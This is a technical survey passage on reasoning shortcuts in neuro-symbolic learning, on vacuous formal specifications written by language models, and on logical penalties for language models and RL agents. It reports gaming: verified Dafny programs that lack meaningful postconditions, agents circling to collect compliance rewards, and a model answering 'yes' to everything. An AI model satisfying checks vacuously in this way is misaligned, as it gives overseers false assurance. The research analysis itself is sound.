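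| System | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 21.1 | 26.2 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 30.4 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepStochLog | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| NeurASP, list of pairs | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, formula | 41.0 | 41.1 | 91.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
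| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |

Takemura and Inoue conclude that systems with explicit grounding, NeurASP and their own matrix method, use additional rules to refine their concepts, whereas the others "struggle to escape initial shortcuts". But 0 + 2 = 2 forces the network to read a 2 correctly, and the original sums then fix 3 and 4. Only the intended reading is left from Case 2 onwards, so the examples added in later cases don't remove any ambiguity. A network that still misreads digits in Case 2 has failed to fit the sums, which by definition is not a reasoning shortcut.

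NeurASP's 41.1% accuracy in Case 1 suggests that all ten runs learned a shortcut. A network that has learned either shortcut reads all the zeros and ones correctly and every other digit wrong. The MNIST test set contains 5,139 images of the digits 0 to 4, of which 980 are zeros and 1,135 are ones, so such a network scores 41.2%. A network that calls every image a 0 scores 19.1%, which is the figure for the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. A network that does this gets nearly all the sums wrong, so these systems had probably not reached a shortcut at all.

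The matrix method's 68.3% in Case 2 would fit about half of the runs succeeding and the rest still misreading 2, 3 and 4. NeurASP with the formula stayed at 41.1%, although the list of pairs reached 97.4% with the same information. All these runs have only one correct reading, so the differences must come from optimisation or the implementation.

The matrix method's result in Case 1 is harder to explain. In the encoding that Takemura and Inoue print, the rule for the sum 5 requires the first image to be a 2 and the second to be a 3, whereas the programs for the other systems also allow a 3 and a 2, or a 4 and a 1. The rule for the sum 6 likewise requires a 2 and a 4. The sum therefore determines the label of each digit, so the task is unambiguous even in Case 1. If they used this encoding in the experiment, the 41.1% is another failure of optimisation, and the method had an advantage in every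 case. Otherwise, the printed program does not describe the experiment.

DeepProbLog's score of 0.2% is also suspicious. Random guessing among ten digits would score 10%, and a network that reads the digits in any way that fits the sums would get the zeros and ones right. A score this far below chance requires either a systematic mismatch, such as a network that always outputs a digit above 4, or an error in the scoring. The printed code for the semantic loss also computes the same probability as DeepProbLog, so the two systems should behave alike.

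The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that explicit grounding protects against misread symbols. Another experiment in the same paper gives it more support. The label was the remainder of the sum after division by 9. With 25,600 examples, DeepProbLog read 89.5% of the digits correctly, the semantic loss 88.0%, NeurASP 77.4% and the matrix method 63.5%. The best accuracy one can expect is about 90%, because these labels cannot distinguish a 0 from a 9.

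### Counting shortcuts before training

Engineers can test a task for ambiguity before they train a network. The rsbench collection of Bortolotti and colleagues includes a program that counts a task's shortcuts. It represents each possible reading as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each true concept and a column for each name the network can give it. For MNIST-Half, the table has 25 entries, and a 1 in the row for 2 and the column for 3 means the network reads a 2 as a 3. Logical formulas require exactly one 1 in each row and a correct label for every training example. Of the 5⁵ = 3,125 tables with one 1 per row, three satisfy the formulas, and two of these are shortcuts.

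Counting the solutions of a logical formula is called model counting. An exact count takes too long for larger tasks, so rsbench uses an approximate counter, whose estimate falls within a chosen margin of the true count with a chosen probability. Even approximate counting is feasible only if the network reads each part of the input separately, because otherwise the table becomes far too large.

If the count of shortcuts is zero, any remaining errors must come from training or a violated assumption. A large count is less conclusive, because the number of shortcuts does not predict which reading a network will learn. An engineer who wants to repair the task may find a solver that lists the shortcuts more useful than the count, since the list shows which concepts need labels.

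### Checking the concepts of a trained network

After training, the most reliable test is to compare the network's concepts with a small labelled set, which takes far fewer labels than training does. If a network misreads at least half of all pedestrians, the chance that it reads all ten of a random sample correctly is less than one in a thousand. If it misreads 10% of pedestrians, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of revealing a mistake. The images should show the concepts separately, because a network that has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" labels both correctly whenever they appear together.

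A table of true against predicted concepts shows which names the network has confused. Bortolotti and colleagues also measure collapse, which is the share of available names that the network never uses. Collapse is 0.7 for a network that reads all digits as 3, 5 or 7, but 0 for one that swaps even and odd digits, so collapse alone doesn't reveal the swap. If a network has only swapped names, the engineer can use the labelled images to rename its outputs, but renaming can't separate concepts that the network has merged.

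An engineer can check for shortcuts without concept labels by training several networks and comparing the concepts they learn. If the networks all fit the task labels perfectly but learn different concepts, the task has shortcuts. Agreement does not rule out shortcuts, because training may favour the same wrong reading every time.

### BEARS: doubt about ambiguous concepts

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) turn this comparison into a training method in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*. They accept that a network may be unable to learn some of the intended concepts, and want it to have low confidence in exactly those.

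BEARS trains several concept extractors to predict the labels accurately, with an extra loss term that rewards each one for predicting concepts differently from the others. In the driving task, one extractor may classify both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", while another classifies both as "pedestrian", but both have to recognise green lights. The system then averages their predictions, so for a pedestrian it gives probability 0.5 to "pedestrian only" and 0.5 to "red light only". The car must stop in either case, so averaging does not make the action any less certain. The system also remains confident about green lights.

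In experiments with three systems on four datasets, including driving scenes, BEARS produced more accurate confidence estimates for concepts than other methods of estimating uncertainty. Ensembles of five to ten extractors were enough, though training them takes five to ten times as much computation as training one. The method does not correct any concept, and it can't reveal a misreading that all the extractors share. It may be most useful for deciding which concepts to label. Marconato and colleagues found that asking people about the most uncertain concepts improved the network with fewer labels than ordinary methods of choosing examples.

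### Why independent predictions cannot express this doubt

Training a single network to give "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each would take less computation than BEARS. But most neuro-symbolic systems predict each concept independently, because this makes the calculations much faster. The probability of "neither" would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the car would stop with a probability of only 0.75. BEARS avoids this because it averages over whole combinations of concepts, and "neither" is not among them.

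van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, study the problem with XOR on pairs of handwritten zeros and ones. Their networks read each image separately, so the only shortcut is to swap the two digits. For an image of a 0 next to a 1, an honest expression of doubt would give probability 0.5 to "0, 1" and 0.5 to "1, 0".

Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and the second image show a 1. To be certain that the digits differ, the network must exclude "1, 1" and "0, 0", so

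pq = 0 and (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.

The first equation requires p or q to be 0, and the second requires p or q to be 1, so the only solutions are p = 0, q = 1 and p = 1, q = 0. An independent network that predicts the label perfectly must therefore assign probability 1 to one of the two readings, although the data don't favor either. If p and q are both 0.5, its label prediction is as uncertain as its digit predictions.

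In the experiment, all 20 independent networks learned to predict the labels, and 11 of them learned the shortcut with high confidence. Van Krieken and colleagues also trained a network with one output for each of the four combinations, and this one learned to give 0.5 to both valid readings. It needed a loss that rewards spreading probability evenly over all combinations that fit the label, because under the ordinary loss even flexible networks tend to put nearly all their probability on one reading.

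A network that treats symbols as independent can still express some kinds of uncertainty. For example, it can be certain that there is a pedestrian and undecided about whether the light is red, since the car has to stop either way. But van Krieken and colleagues prove that such networks can represent uncertainty between shortcuts only in rare cases. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) had questioned whether the independence assumption matters in practice. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the problem tested in that paper has no shortcuts.

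BDD-OIA has 21 concepts, so a network with one output per combination would need about two million outputs. NeSyDM, published by van Krieken and colleagues in 2026, avoids this by filling in the concepts in several steps, so that later predictions can depend on earlier ones. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, NeSyDM's confidence reflects its accuracy at least as well as BEARS's does, and it needs only one network.

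## Does building the rule into the network avoid the problem?

A fixed penalty makes a network less likely to break a rule but does not prevent it. Engineers can instead increase the penalty during training until the network satisfies the rule, or attach an output layer that cannot produce a forbidden combination. Both methods enforce the rule more reliably than a fixed penalty, but neither determines what the symbols in the rule refer to.

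### Fixed weights and rising weights

Take the pedestrian rule again, with its product penalty a(1 − c). Suppose the network is certain that there is a pedestrian, so a = 1, but the drivers in the training data stopped in only 70% of such scenes. With cross-entropy as the task loss, training minimises

−0.7 log c − 0.3 log(1 − c) + λ(1 − c).

Without the penalty, *c* ends at 0.7, which matches the drivers. A weight of 1 raises it to 0.84 and a weight of 10 to 0.97. No finite weight raises it to 1, because values closer to 0.7 fit the data better.

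A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that the training program adjusts. The engineer chooses a level for the penalty, say at most 0.01, and the program alternates ordinary gradient steps with the update

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (penalty − 0.01)),

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the penalty is above the level and falls when it is below. In the example it settles at about 29, where *c* is 0.99. Hardly anyone would have guessed 29 in advance.

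Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that engineers should use such methods whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Of the 20 fixed weights they tried, spanning six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. With a multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes reached the target with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it. They admit that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

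For some problems, no fixed penalty weight gives the right solution. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The solution is x = π/6. But with a penalty weight λ, the curve cos x + λ sin x is shaped like a hill, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. If λ is below 1, that point is π/2, which breaks the constraint. If λ is above 1, it is 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos x larger than necessary. Using a Lagrange multiplier did give π/6, but only after Ramirez and colleagues damped its updates.

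None of this removes the vacuous solution. If "pedestrian" has no labels, the network can leave *c* at 0.7 and lower *a* to 0.03. The penalty is then 0.009, within the permitted level, and the task loss is as low as it can be. The optimiser has found the best solution to the constrained problem as the engineer stated it. A multiplier scales the whole penalty, so it does not change the balance between the two halves of the rule. The dual variables of Li and colleagues, which are easily confused with these multipliers, do change that balance. PD, the method of Nandwani and colleagues, also uses multipliers, and neither of its two versions recognised a single six in the digit experiment.

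Both fixed and adjustable weights act on the training examples, so a rule that holds on those examples may still fail on new images. Ramirez and colleagues accept this, but reply that a fixed penalty need not generalise any better.

### A layer that cannot break the rule

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the network's last layer with one that removes forbidden combinations. The layer multiplies the probability of each combination by 1 if the rule permits it and by 0 if not, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. For the earlier prediction of 0.8 for the pedestrian and 0.1 for stopping, with the two treated as independent, this gives:

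| Pedestrian | Car stops | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| yes | no | 0.72 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| no | no | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The rule now holds with certainty, but the most probable combination is an empty road and a car that drives on. The layer has satisfied the rule vacuously in a single step. (In practice, these layers usually start from a distribution in which outputs can depend on each other, and they compile the rule to avoid listing every combination.)

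In *CCN+*, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues describe their method as a way to make any network "compliant by design". Its layer corrects outputs one at a time in a preset order, and *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) points out that different orders produce different layers. If "pedestrian" comes first, the layer applies the rule as "if there is a pedestrian, stop" and corrects the action. If "stop" comes first, the layer applies the same rule as "if the car does not stop, there is no pedestrian" and deletes the pedestrian. The output complies with the rule in both cases, so whoever writes a safety rule for such a layer has to choose the order carefully.

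All these layers guarantee that the output obeys the rule on every input. The guarantee follows from the layer's arithmetic, so it would hold even for an untrained network. Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with the semantic loss on three tasks: finding the shortest path through a small grid, predicting how people rank four kinds of sushi, and finding the cheapest route across a map from the computer game Warcraft II.

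| Task | Valid, no rule (%) | Valid, semantic loss (%) | Valid, layer (%) | Exactly right, no rule (%) | Exactly right, semantic loss (%) | Exactly right, layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | 7.0 | 75.2 | 100 | 5.6 | 28.5 | 37.6 |
| Sushi ranking | 2.7 | 69.8 | 100 | 1.0 | 15.0 | 20.8 |
| Warcraft route | 56.9 | 61.2 | 100 | 55.0 | 59.4 | 78.2 |

The layer also improved accuracy on all three tasks, but most of its valid sushi rankings were still wrong.

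Such layers used to be too slow for large problems. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, November 2026) presented a faster one, which also works through the outputs in order and replaces each forbidden value with the most probable permitted one. On Warcraft maps of 30 by 30 squares, the semantic probabilistic layer and CCN+ both exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example. The plain network found a valid route on 6.4% of the maps and the optimal route on 5.1%. With CASPER, every route was valid and 12.1% were optimal.

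The most informative test removed the CASPER layer after training. On maps of 12 by 12 squares, the network then produced valid routes 60.5% of the time, no better than the 62.5% for a network that had never had the layer. When the layer was added to a network only after training, the network found the lowest-cost route on 78.3% of these maps, almost the same as the 78.7% for a network trained with the layer. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from correcting the outputs, and the network itself seems to have learned little about valid routes.

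The pedestrian rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct answer is "pedestrian, stop", and the network assigns a probability of 1 to the pedestrian but only 0.1 to stopping. The semantic loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. A semantic probabilistic layer rules out "pedestrian, no stop", which leaves "pedestrian, stop" with a probability of 1. The loss is then zero, so training does not correct the network's low probability of stopping. In CASPER, the correction also blocks part of the gradient, so Konathala and colleagues add a penalty on the distance between the raw and corrected outputs. This penalty raised the share of optimal routes by only about one percentage point.

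### Where a hard constraint is the right tool

For many rules, it hardly matters whether the network has learned anything, as long as the output complies. A route is valid if its squares connect, which anyone can check by looking. Konathala and colleagues mention a system that recommends combinations of medicines and must never include a pair known to be dangerous together. The medicines' names have a fixed meaning outside the network, so a pharmacist can check the prescription against a list of dangerous pairs. For a rule like this, a layer that excludes those pairs is plainly better than a penalty that makes them rare.

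*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) is a software package of such layers, which users can also attach to a model they cannot retrain. One example is a generator of artificial patient records, in which the highest haemoglobin value must be at least as large as the lowest. Another is a network that labels road scenes and must obey 243 rules. Without the layer, it sometimes placed the same pedestrian on the left and right pavements at once. Training with the layer made this impossible and raised the average precision from 0.288 to 0.303. Here the concepts had labels in training, so the network did not have to learn their meaning from the rules.

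Even then, the layer enforces only the rules the engineer has written. Stoian and colleagues illustrate the package with the rule that a traffic light shows exactly one of three colours. They write this as four clauses, each beginning with "not a traffic light, or". A network that reports no traffic light therefore satisfies all four, and the layer would not correct it if it also reported red and green together.

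### The same shortcuts in every architecture

When a rule mentions concepts without labels, even a perfect layer acts only on the network's predictions of them, as in the ambulance example.

Changing the architecture cannot repair this, for a reason that is visible in the condition that every deterministic shortcut α meets:

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the training data. Neither α(g) nor g leaves any concept uncertain, so the condition uses the inference layer β only where every correct architecture must agree, because the rules themselves fix the answer. "Red light, no pedestrian" means "stop" in probabilistic logic, in fuzzy logic and in a table of cases. If one architecture admits the map that turns pedestrians into red lights, so do all the others, provided that the same concept extractor is available to them. The counting theorem gives the same number for each of them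 for this reason.

Architectures can differ when concepts are uncertain, but Marconato and colleagues report that for DeepProbLog, the semantic loss, and semantic probabilistic layers, every non-deterministic shortcut is a mixture of deterministic ones.

The semantic loss and a probabilistic inference layer such as DeepProbLog's agree even more closely. Given the label "stop", both add up the probabilities of all combinations of concepts that require stopping and take minus the logarithm of the sum. Either loss is zero exactly when the extractor puts all its probability on combinations that fit the label, so the best extractors for one are also the best for the other. This assumes that the rules give every combination a label. If they forbid some combinations, a layer that renormalises can again have zero loss even when the extractor puts probability on them. After training, DeepProbLog still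 derives the label from the concepts, but a network trained with the semantic loss predicts it with an ordinary output, which may break the rule.

This fits the earlier experiments, in which CCN+ misread almost every digit in MNIST-EvenOdd, and DeepProbLog and NeurASP recognised none of the missing sixes.

### Proving things about a learned "pedestrian"

Formal verification can cover every input, not just test images, but a proof needs a precise statement, and nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Marconato and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to use a trained concept extractor as the definition and translate it into logic along with the rest. The statement "the car always stops for pedestrians" then becomes "for every image, if the extractor's output for 'pedestrian' is above one half, the action is 'stop'."

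What this proves depends on the extractor. If the extractor never reports pedestrians, the statement is vacuously true. A vacuity check would find this, because no image makes the antecedent true. If the extractor has swapped pedestrians and red lights, many images make the antecedent true, so the statement passes the check, but the proof is about red lights. An engineer could instead use a separate detector trained on labelled pedestrians, but if it misses 2% of them, the proof doesn't establish what the car does for those 2%. The extractor's errors therefore limit what the proof shows, and only labelled images can show how large those errors are. A statement like "the highest haemoglobin value is at least as large as the lowest" needs no extractor, so its proof doesn't have this limitation.

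### Formal specifications written by AI

An older version of this problem occurs in the verification of ordinary programs. A specification typically consists of a precondition, which is what the program may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which is what must be true of its result. If no input can meet the precondition, the verifier accepts any program. It also accepts a program whose postcondition requires nothing of interest. Language models now write many specifications, so it matters in practice how often these are trivial.

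Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They reran a published method with the model Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of programming exercises. They then used a simple syntax check to determine whether each accepted program had a postcondition, and whether that postcondition referred to anything defined in a separate specification. The last two columns are shares of the accepted programs.

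| Exercises | Accepted by the verifier (%) | Has a postcondition (%) | Refers to the specification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2 | 10.6 | 2.3 |

About nine in ten "verified" programs thus had no formal statement of what they should compute. This reflects the method more than the model, because the worked example in the prompt had no postcondition either. The verifier had still proved other properties, such as termination. Vempaty and colleagues also stress that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, so the last column does not measure how often postconditions are vacuous.

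Their own system requires the reference, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one collection and 14.8% on another. They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a non-negative result, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

When a model writes full specifications, trivial ones may be rare. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failed Dafny specifications and found that only 4 were trivial, while 60 were weaker than a reference specification and 51 could not be verified. No rate for impossible preconditions seems to have been published. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) reports that models generally formalise preconditions better than postconditions, which also suggests that weak postconditions are the more common problem. People make such mistakes too. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own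 Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites a report by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of formulas were vacuous in the first runs of hardware verification at IBM.

Hardware engineers have the best tools for detecting an impossible "if" part. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) uses a commercial verifier to check whether the "if" part of each AI-written rule can ever occur. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) proposes reporting the share of vacuous proofs as a measure of quality. The causes it lists include "if" parts that never become active, assumptions that exclude too much, and signal names that do not match the design. *LASA* (2025) instead prompts the model to check its own rules against nine criteria for vacuity. This is a weaker test because it relies on the model's judgement rather than a search through the design's behaviour.

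Weak postconditions are harder to detect because they contain no impossible conditions. One test is to check whether they reject deliberately broken programs. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) found that many AI-written assertions either fail on correct programs or are too weak to reject broken ones. The strictest test is to prove that the new specification is equivalent to a trusted one, which someone must already have written. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports very low success rates for such proofs, even with the best models it considers.

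## What happens when logical penalties are used on language models and agents?

The experiments described so far trained classifiers, whose output is a short list of numbers. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Some researchers have trained both on formal rules, mostly with small models and simple games. These networks also satisfied rules for the wrong reasons, and the agents sometimes did so by making the task last longer, which a classifier cannot do.

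### A list of forbidden words

To calculate the semantic loss, the training program needs the probability that the output obeys the rule. For a language model this is intractable even for very simple rules, because the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, use an approximation:

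1. The model writes a text.
2. For each position in the text, the program tries every possible token while leaving the rest unchanged, and calculates how probable each version is.
3. The program treats these probabilities as independent from one position to the next and puts them into the ordinary semantic loss.

The penalty therefore covers only the text that the model wrote and close variations of it.

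Their rule for language models was that no word from a list of slurs and swear words may appear. If every forbidden word is a single token, and bᵢ is the probability of a forbidden word at position i, the loss is

−log(1 − b₁) − log(1 − b₂) − … − log(1 − bₙ).

This rule has no "if" part, so there is no antecedent to make false.

They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and tested it on almost 100,000 text openings. The model continued each opening 25 times, and an automated classifier rated how toxic the continuations were. The table gives the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. For the last column, they also blocked the forbidden words during generation.

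| Training | Toxic (%) | Toxic with words blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 34.11 | 27.92 |
| Further training on its own non-toxic texts | 14.05 | 10.73 |
| The same, with the logical penalty | 9.80 | 9.20 |

The penalty accounts only for the drop in toxicity from 14.05% to 9.80%; the rest came from the further training. Blocking the listed words makes the rule hold in every text, but the original model's toxicity was still 27.92% with them blocked, so most of it did not depend on those words. The model seems to have learned something beyond the rule from the penalty, probably because making swear words less likely also changes the sentences that lead up to them. With CASPER, by contrast, nearly all the benefit came from correcting the output.

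An empty text also contains no forbidden words. Ahmed and colleagues tried NeuroLogic decoding, which searches for probable texts that obey rules about words. It produced nothing for at least 30% of a random sample of openings, and these would count as successes if only toxicity were measured. To detect this kind of damage in the trained models, the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity was 25.85 for the original model, 28.72 after the further training and 28.14 with the penalty, so the penalty did not lower toxicity by ruining the model's language.

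A penalty seems to help more when the rules narrow down the answer further. In sudoku, a grid that obeys all the rules and keeps the given numbers is the solution, and the penalty raised the share of solved puzzles from 22.4% to 28.2%. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested the ordinary semantic loss on 18 tasks with rules written by language models. Even when these rules were equivalent to the correct ones, the average F1 score rose by at most 0.02, though on sudoku it rose by 0.11 to 0.15. On several simpler tasks, the network obeyed the rules more than 98% of the time without a penalty.

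### If an albatross is a bird

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) trained language models on if-then rules such as "if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal". They asked the model "Is an albatross a bird?" and used the probability of "yes" as the truth value of the statement. Each answer was a single token, so they could calculate the semantic loss exactly.

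In one version, they add the known truth value of the antecedent to the rule. If the antecedent is true, only one row of the truth table remains, the one in which both halves are true, and the loss becomes

−log(ac) = −log a − log c.

The gradient now raises both halves, so it no longer pushes the model to satisfy the rule vacuously by making the antecedent false. With *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.1, it raises the antecedent's score with strength 0.2 and the consequent's with strength 0.9. But −log *a* − log *c* is also the ordinary cross-entropy for two statements labelled "true". The program has used the rule to derive a label for the consequent and then trained on it. Its success is evidence for deriving labels from rules, but provides little evidence about penalties that leave the antecedent free.

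Calanzone and colleagues measured the two halves separately. They trained Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts about seven plants, animals and objects, and tested it on 85 others. The last column shows how often the model accepts a rule's consequent when it accepts the antecedent.

| Training | F1 on antecedents | F1 on consequents | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
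| None | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Labels for antecedents | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Labels for antecedents, and rules | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10% of all labels | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 10% of all labels, and rules | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

In the third row both halves improved, so the model did not satisfy the rules by denying the antecedents. The last column means little by itself. In the second row, the model had learned to answer "false" to nearly everything, and about 90% of the facts are false, yet it still satisfied 72% of the rules that counted. In the last row, the rules slightly raised consistency but made the model less accurate on the antecedents. Some of that gain could come from denying true antecedents, which removes their rules from the count. Calanzone and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

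They then trained Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. With if-then rules alone, its F1 score on facts rose from 0.27 to 0.98, but the share of cases in which it answered a statement and its negation consistently fell from 34% to 1%. It must therefore have answered "yes" to both "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". It had learned which properties belong to which animals, but its "yes" no longer meant that the sentence was true. When they added rules about negation, consistency on negations rose to 82% and the F1 score on facts fell to 0.75.

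The choice of answer words mattered too. On reversed rules, such as "if an albatross is not an animal, it is not a bird", the model trained on if-then rules was 7% consistent when it had to answer "true" or "false" and 96% consistent when it had to answer "right" or "wrong". The published average of 52% is far from both results.

### Answering "yes" to everything

Calanzone and colleagues also tested the Llama models on EntailmentBank, a collection of short scientific arguments such as "the ice melts, melting is a phase change, so the ice undergoes a phase change". The model trained on if-then rules satisfied 99% of these implications, which they take as evidence that it can apply what it learned to new rules.

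According to an appendix, when this model had to choose between "yes" and "no", it answered "yes" 2,557 times and never "no", and its other 78 answers were invalid. A model that answers "yes" to every statement can never accept an antecedent and reject its consequent. Accuracy would not have exposed the problem either, because every statement in the test is true. The model trained on all the rules together, which was the most consistent on the earlier test, answered "no" 486 times and satisfied only about 62% of the implications.

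This is the other trivial way to satisfy an if-then rule, making the consequent true everywhere, and a check for false antecedents would not reveal it. The model did not do this on every test. It scored 0.98 when most facts were false, which shows that it could say "no".

### Agents that earn a reward for every step without a violation

In reinforcement learning, the usual way to add a rule is to change the reward. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), an authority writes rules in temporal logic, and the agent receives an extra reward whenever its behaviour so far satisfies them.

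Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that rewarding an agent at each step for satisfying a rule fails when the rule has an "if" part. In their game, a merchant gathers ore and wood and sells them at a market. One rule is "if you are at a tree, do not extract wood". The agent satisfies this rule at every step it spends away from trees, and earns the reward each time. In the experiments, agents learned to go in circles to collect more of these rewards.

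They illustrate this with a small map. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells, and every step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. It can obey the rule and reach the market, break the rule and reach the market with more goods, or stay in an area full of bandits until the game ends. By their calculation, no reward for compliance makes obeying the rule and reaching the market the best option. The reward must exceed 103.1 points per step to make obeying better than breaking the rule, but it must be below 60.0 to make finishing the journey better than staying with the bandits.

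The calculation assumes that the agent loses the reward for only one step when it takes the wood. Under the paper's definition, a "never do this" rule stays broken once the agent breaks it, so the agent should lose the reward for all six remaining steps. The lower limit then falls to 103.1/4.69 = 22.0, and any reward between 22 and 60 would work on this map. The agents' circling is still evidence of a real problem, but the example does not prove that the problem is unavoidable.

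The remedy of Neufeld and colleagues is to give no reward for compliance and to punish violations. If a violation costs one step's reward r, the two schemes are closely related:

reward for compliance = r − r × (1 if the agent breaks the rule, otherwise 0).

Rewarding compliance is equivalent to giving the agent a reward of r at every step and subtracting r for each violation. The constant reward makes no difference when the number of steps is fixed, as it is for a classifier with a fixed set of images. But an agent can often decide how long the game lasts, and the constant reward then gives it a reason to delay. With penalties alone, any penalty above 103.1 points makes obeying the best of the three options.

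### Duties that apply after a violation

Some rules apply only after another rule has been broken. In the merchant's game, one rule is "never enter a dangerous area", and another is "if bandits attack you in a dangerous area, hand over your goods". If an engineer joins the two with "and", entering the area makes the whole formula false, and handing over the goods cannot make it true again. If the agent stays out, the duty to hand over the goods is satisfied automatically. Either way, the duty doesn't affect what the agent learns.

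Neufeld and colleagues therefore punished each violation separately, deducting 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for keeping the goods there. The trained agent handed over its goods in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second. However, the researchers had to change the game so that the agent always moved towards the market.

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), an agent's only rule was to avoid danger. Every route to the market led through a dangerous area, so the agent circled near its home until time ran out. It broke no rule, but it did not do its job. When the researchers added a more important rule, to reach the market before sunset, the agent crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second.

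This paper also replaces hand-picked punishments with calculated ones. The engineer ranks the rules, and the program finds the smallest punishments that enforce the ranking. The punishments were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, although the deadline ranked higher, so the size of a punishment does not show how important its rule is. The calculation took about two and a half hours for this small game.

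Neither paper reports how often the "if" part of a rule was true or how often the agent then did its duty. Both show the agents' routes, so a reader can check this one map at a time. The agents stored their values in tables rather than a neural network, and the game determined whether the merchant was "at a tree", so the agent could not misread the symbols. These experiments therefore test only part of what could go wrong with a learned concept.

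Other recent work also imposes rules through the reward. In *Symplex*, Deane and Ray (2025) infer rules from expert behaviour and add them to the reward as penalties, so the system can learn exceptions to its earlier rules. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps an agent's task separate from its obligations, and warns that designing rewards to express obligations and permissions is "full of pitfalls".

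### How developers usually train rules of conduct

Developers rarely write rules for a chatbot as logical formulas. More often, they collect pairs of responses and have people, or another model that applies written principles, judge which response is better. Some methods train directly on these pairs with a differentiable loss. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) shows how to translate many such losses into logical formulas.

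One case is easy to work out by hand. Let *w* be the probability that the model gives to the better response and *l* the probability of the worse one. Take the rule "if the worse response is acceptable, so is the better one", and assume that exactly one of them is acceptable. Treating *w* and *l* as independent truth values, the semantic loss is

−log [ w(1 − l) / (w(1 − l) + l(1 − w)) ].

ORPO, a training method from 2024, uses a loss of this form. A model can lower this loss without making the better response more likely. If the probabilities of the better response (*w*) and the worse response (*l*) both start at 0.1, the loss is 0.69. If *w* then falls to 0.05 and *l* to 0.005, the loss falls to 0.09, although the better response is half as likely as before. The model has satisfied the rule mostly by making its "if" part less likely. ORPO also trains the model to produce the better response,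 which counteracts this.

Other methods use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues described in 2024, begin with yes-or-no propositions about a response, such as "it contains an apology" or "it judges the user". A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and the method adds a weighted sum of these estimates to a reward for helpfulness. In Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One model learns to predict a reward from the helpfulness judgements, and another learns to predict a harmfulness score from the harmlessness judgements. Training maximises the reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average harmfulness score below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, a single response can still be harmful.

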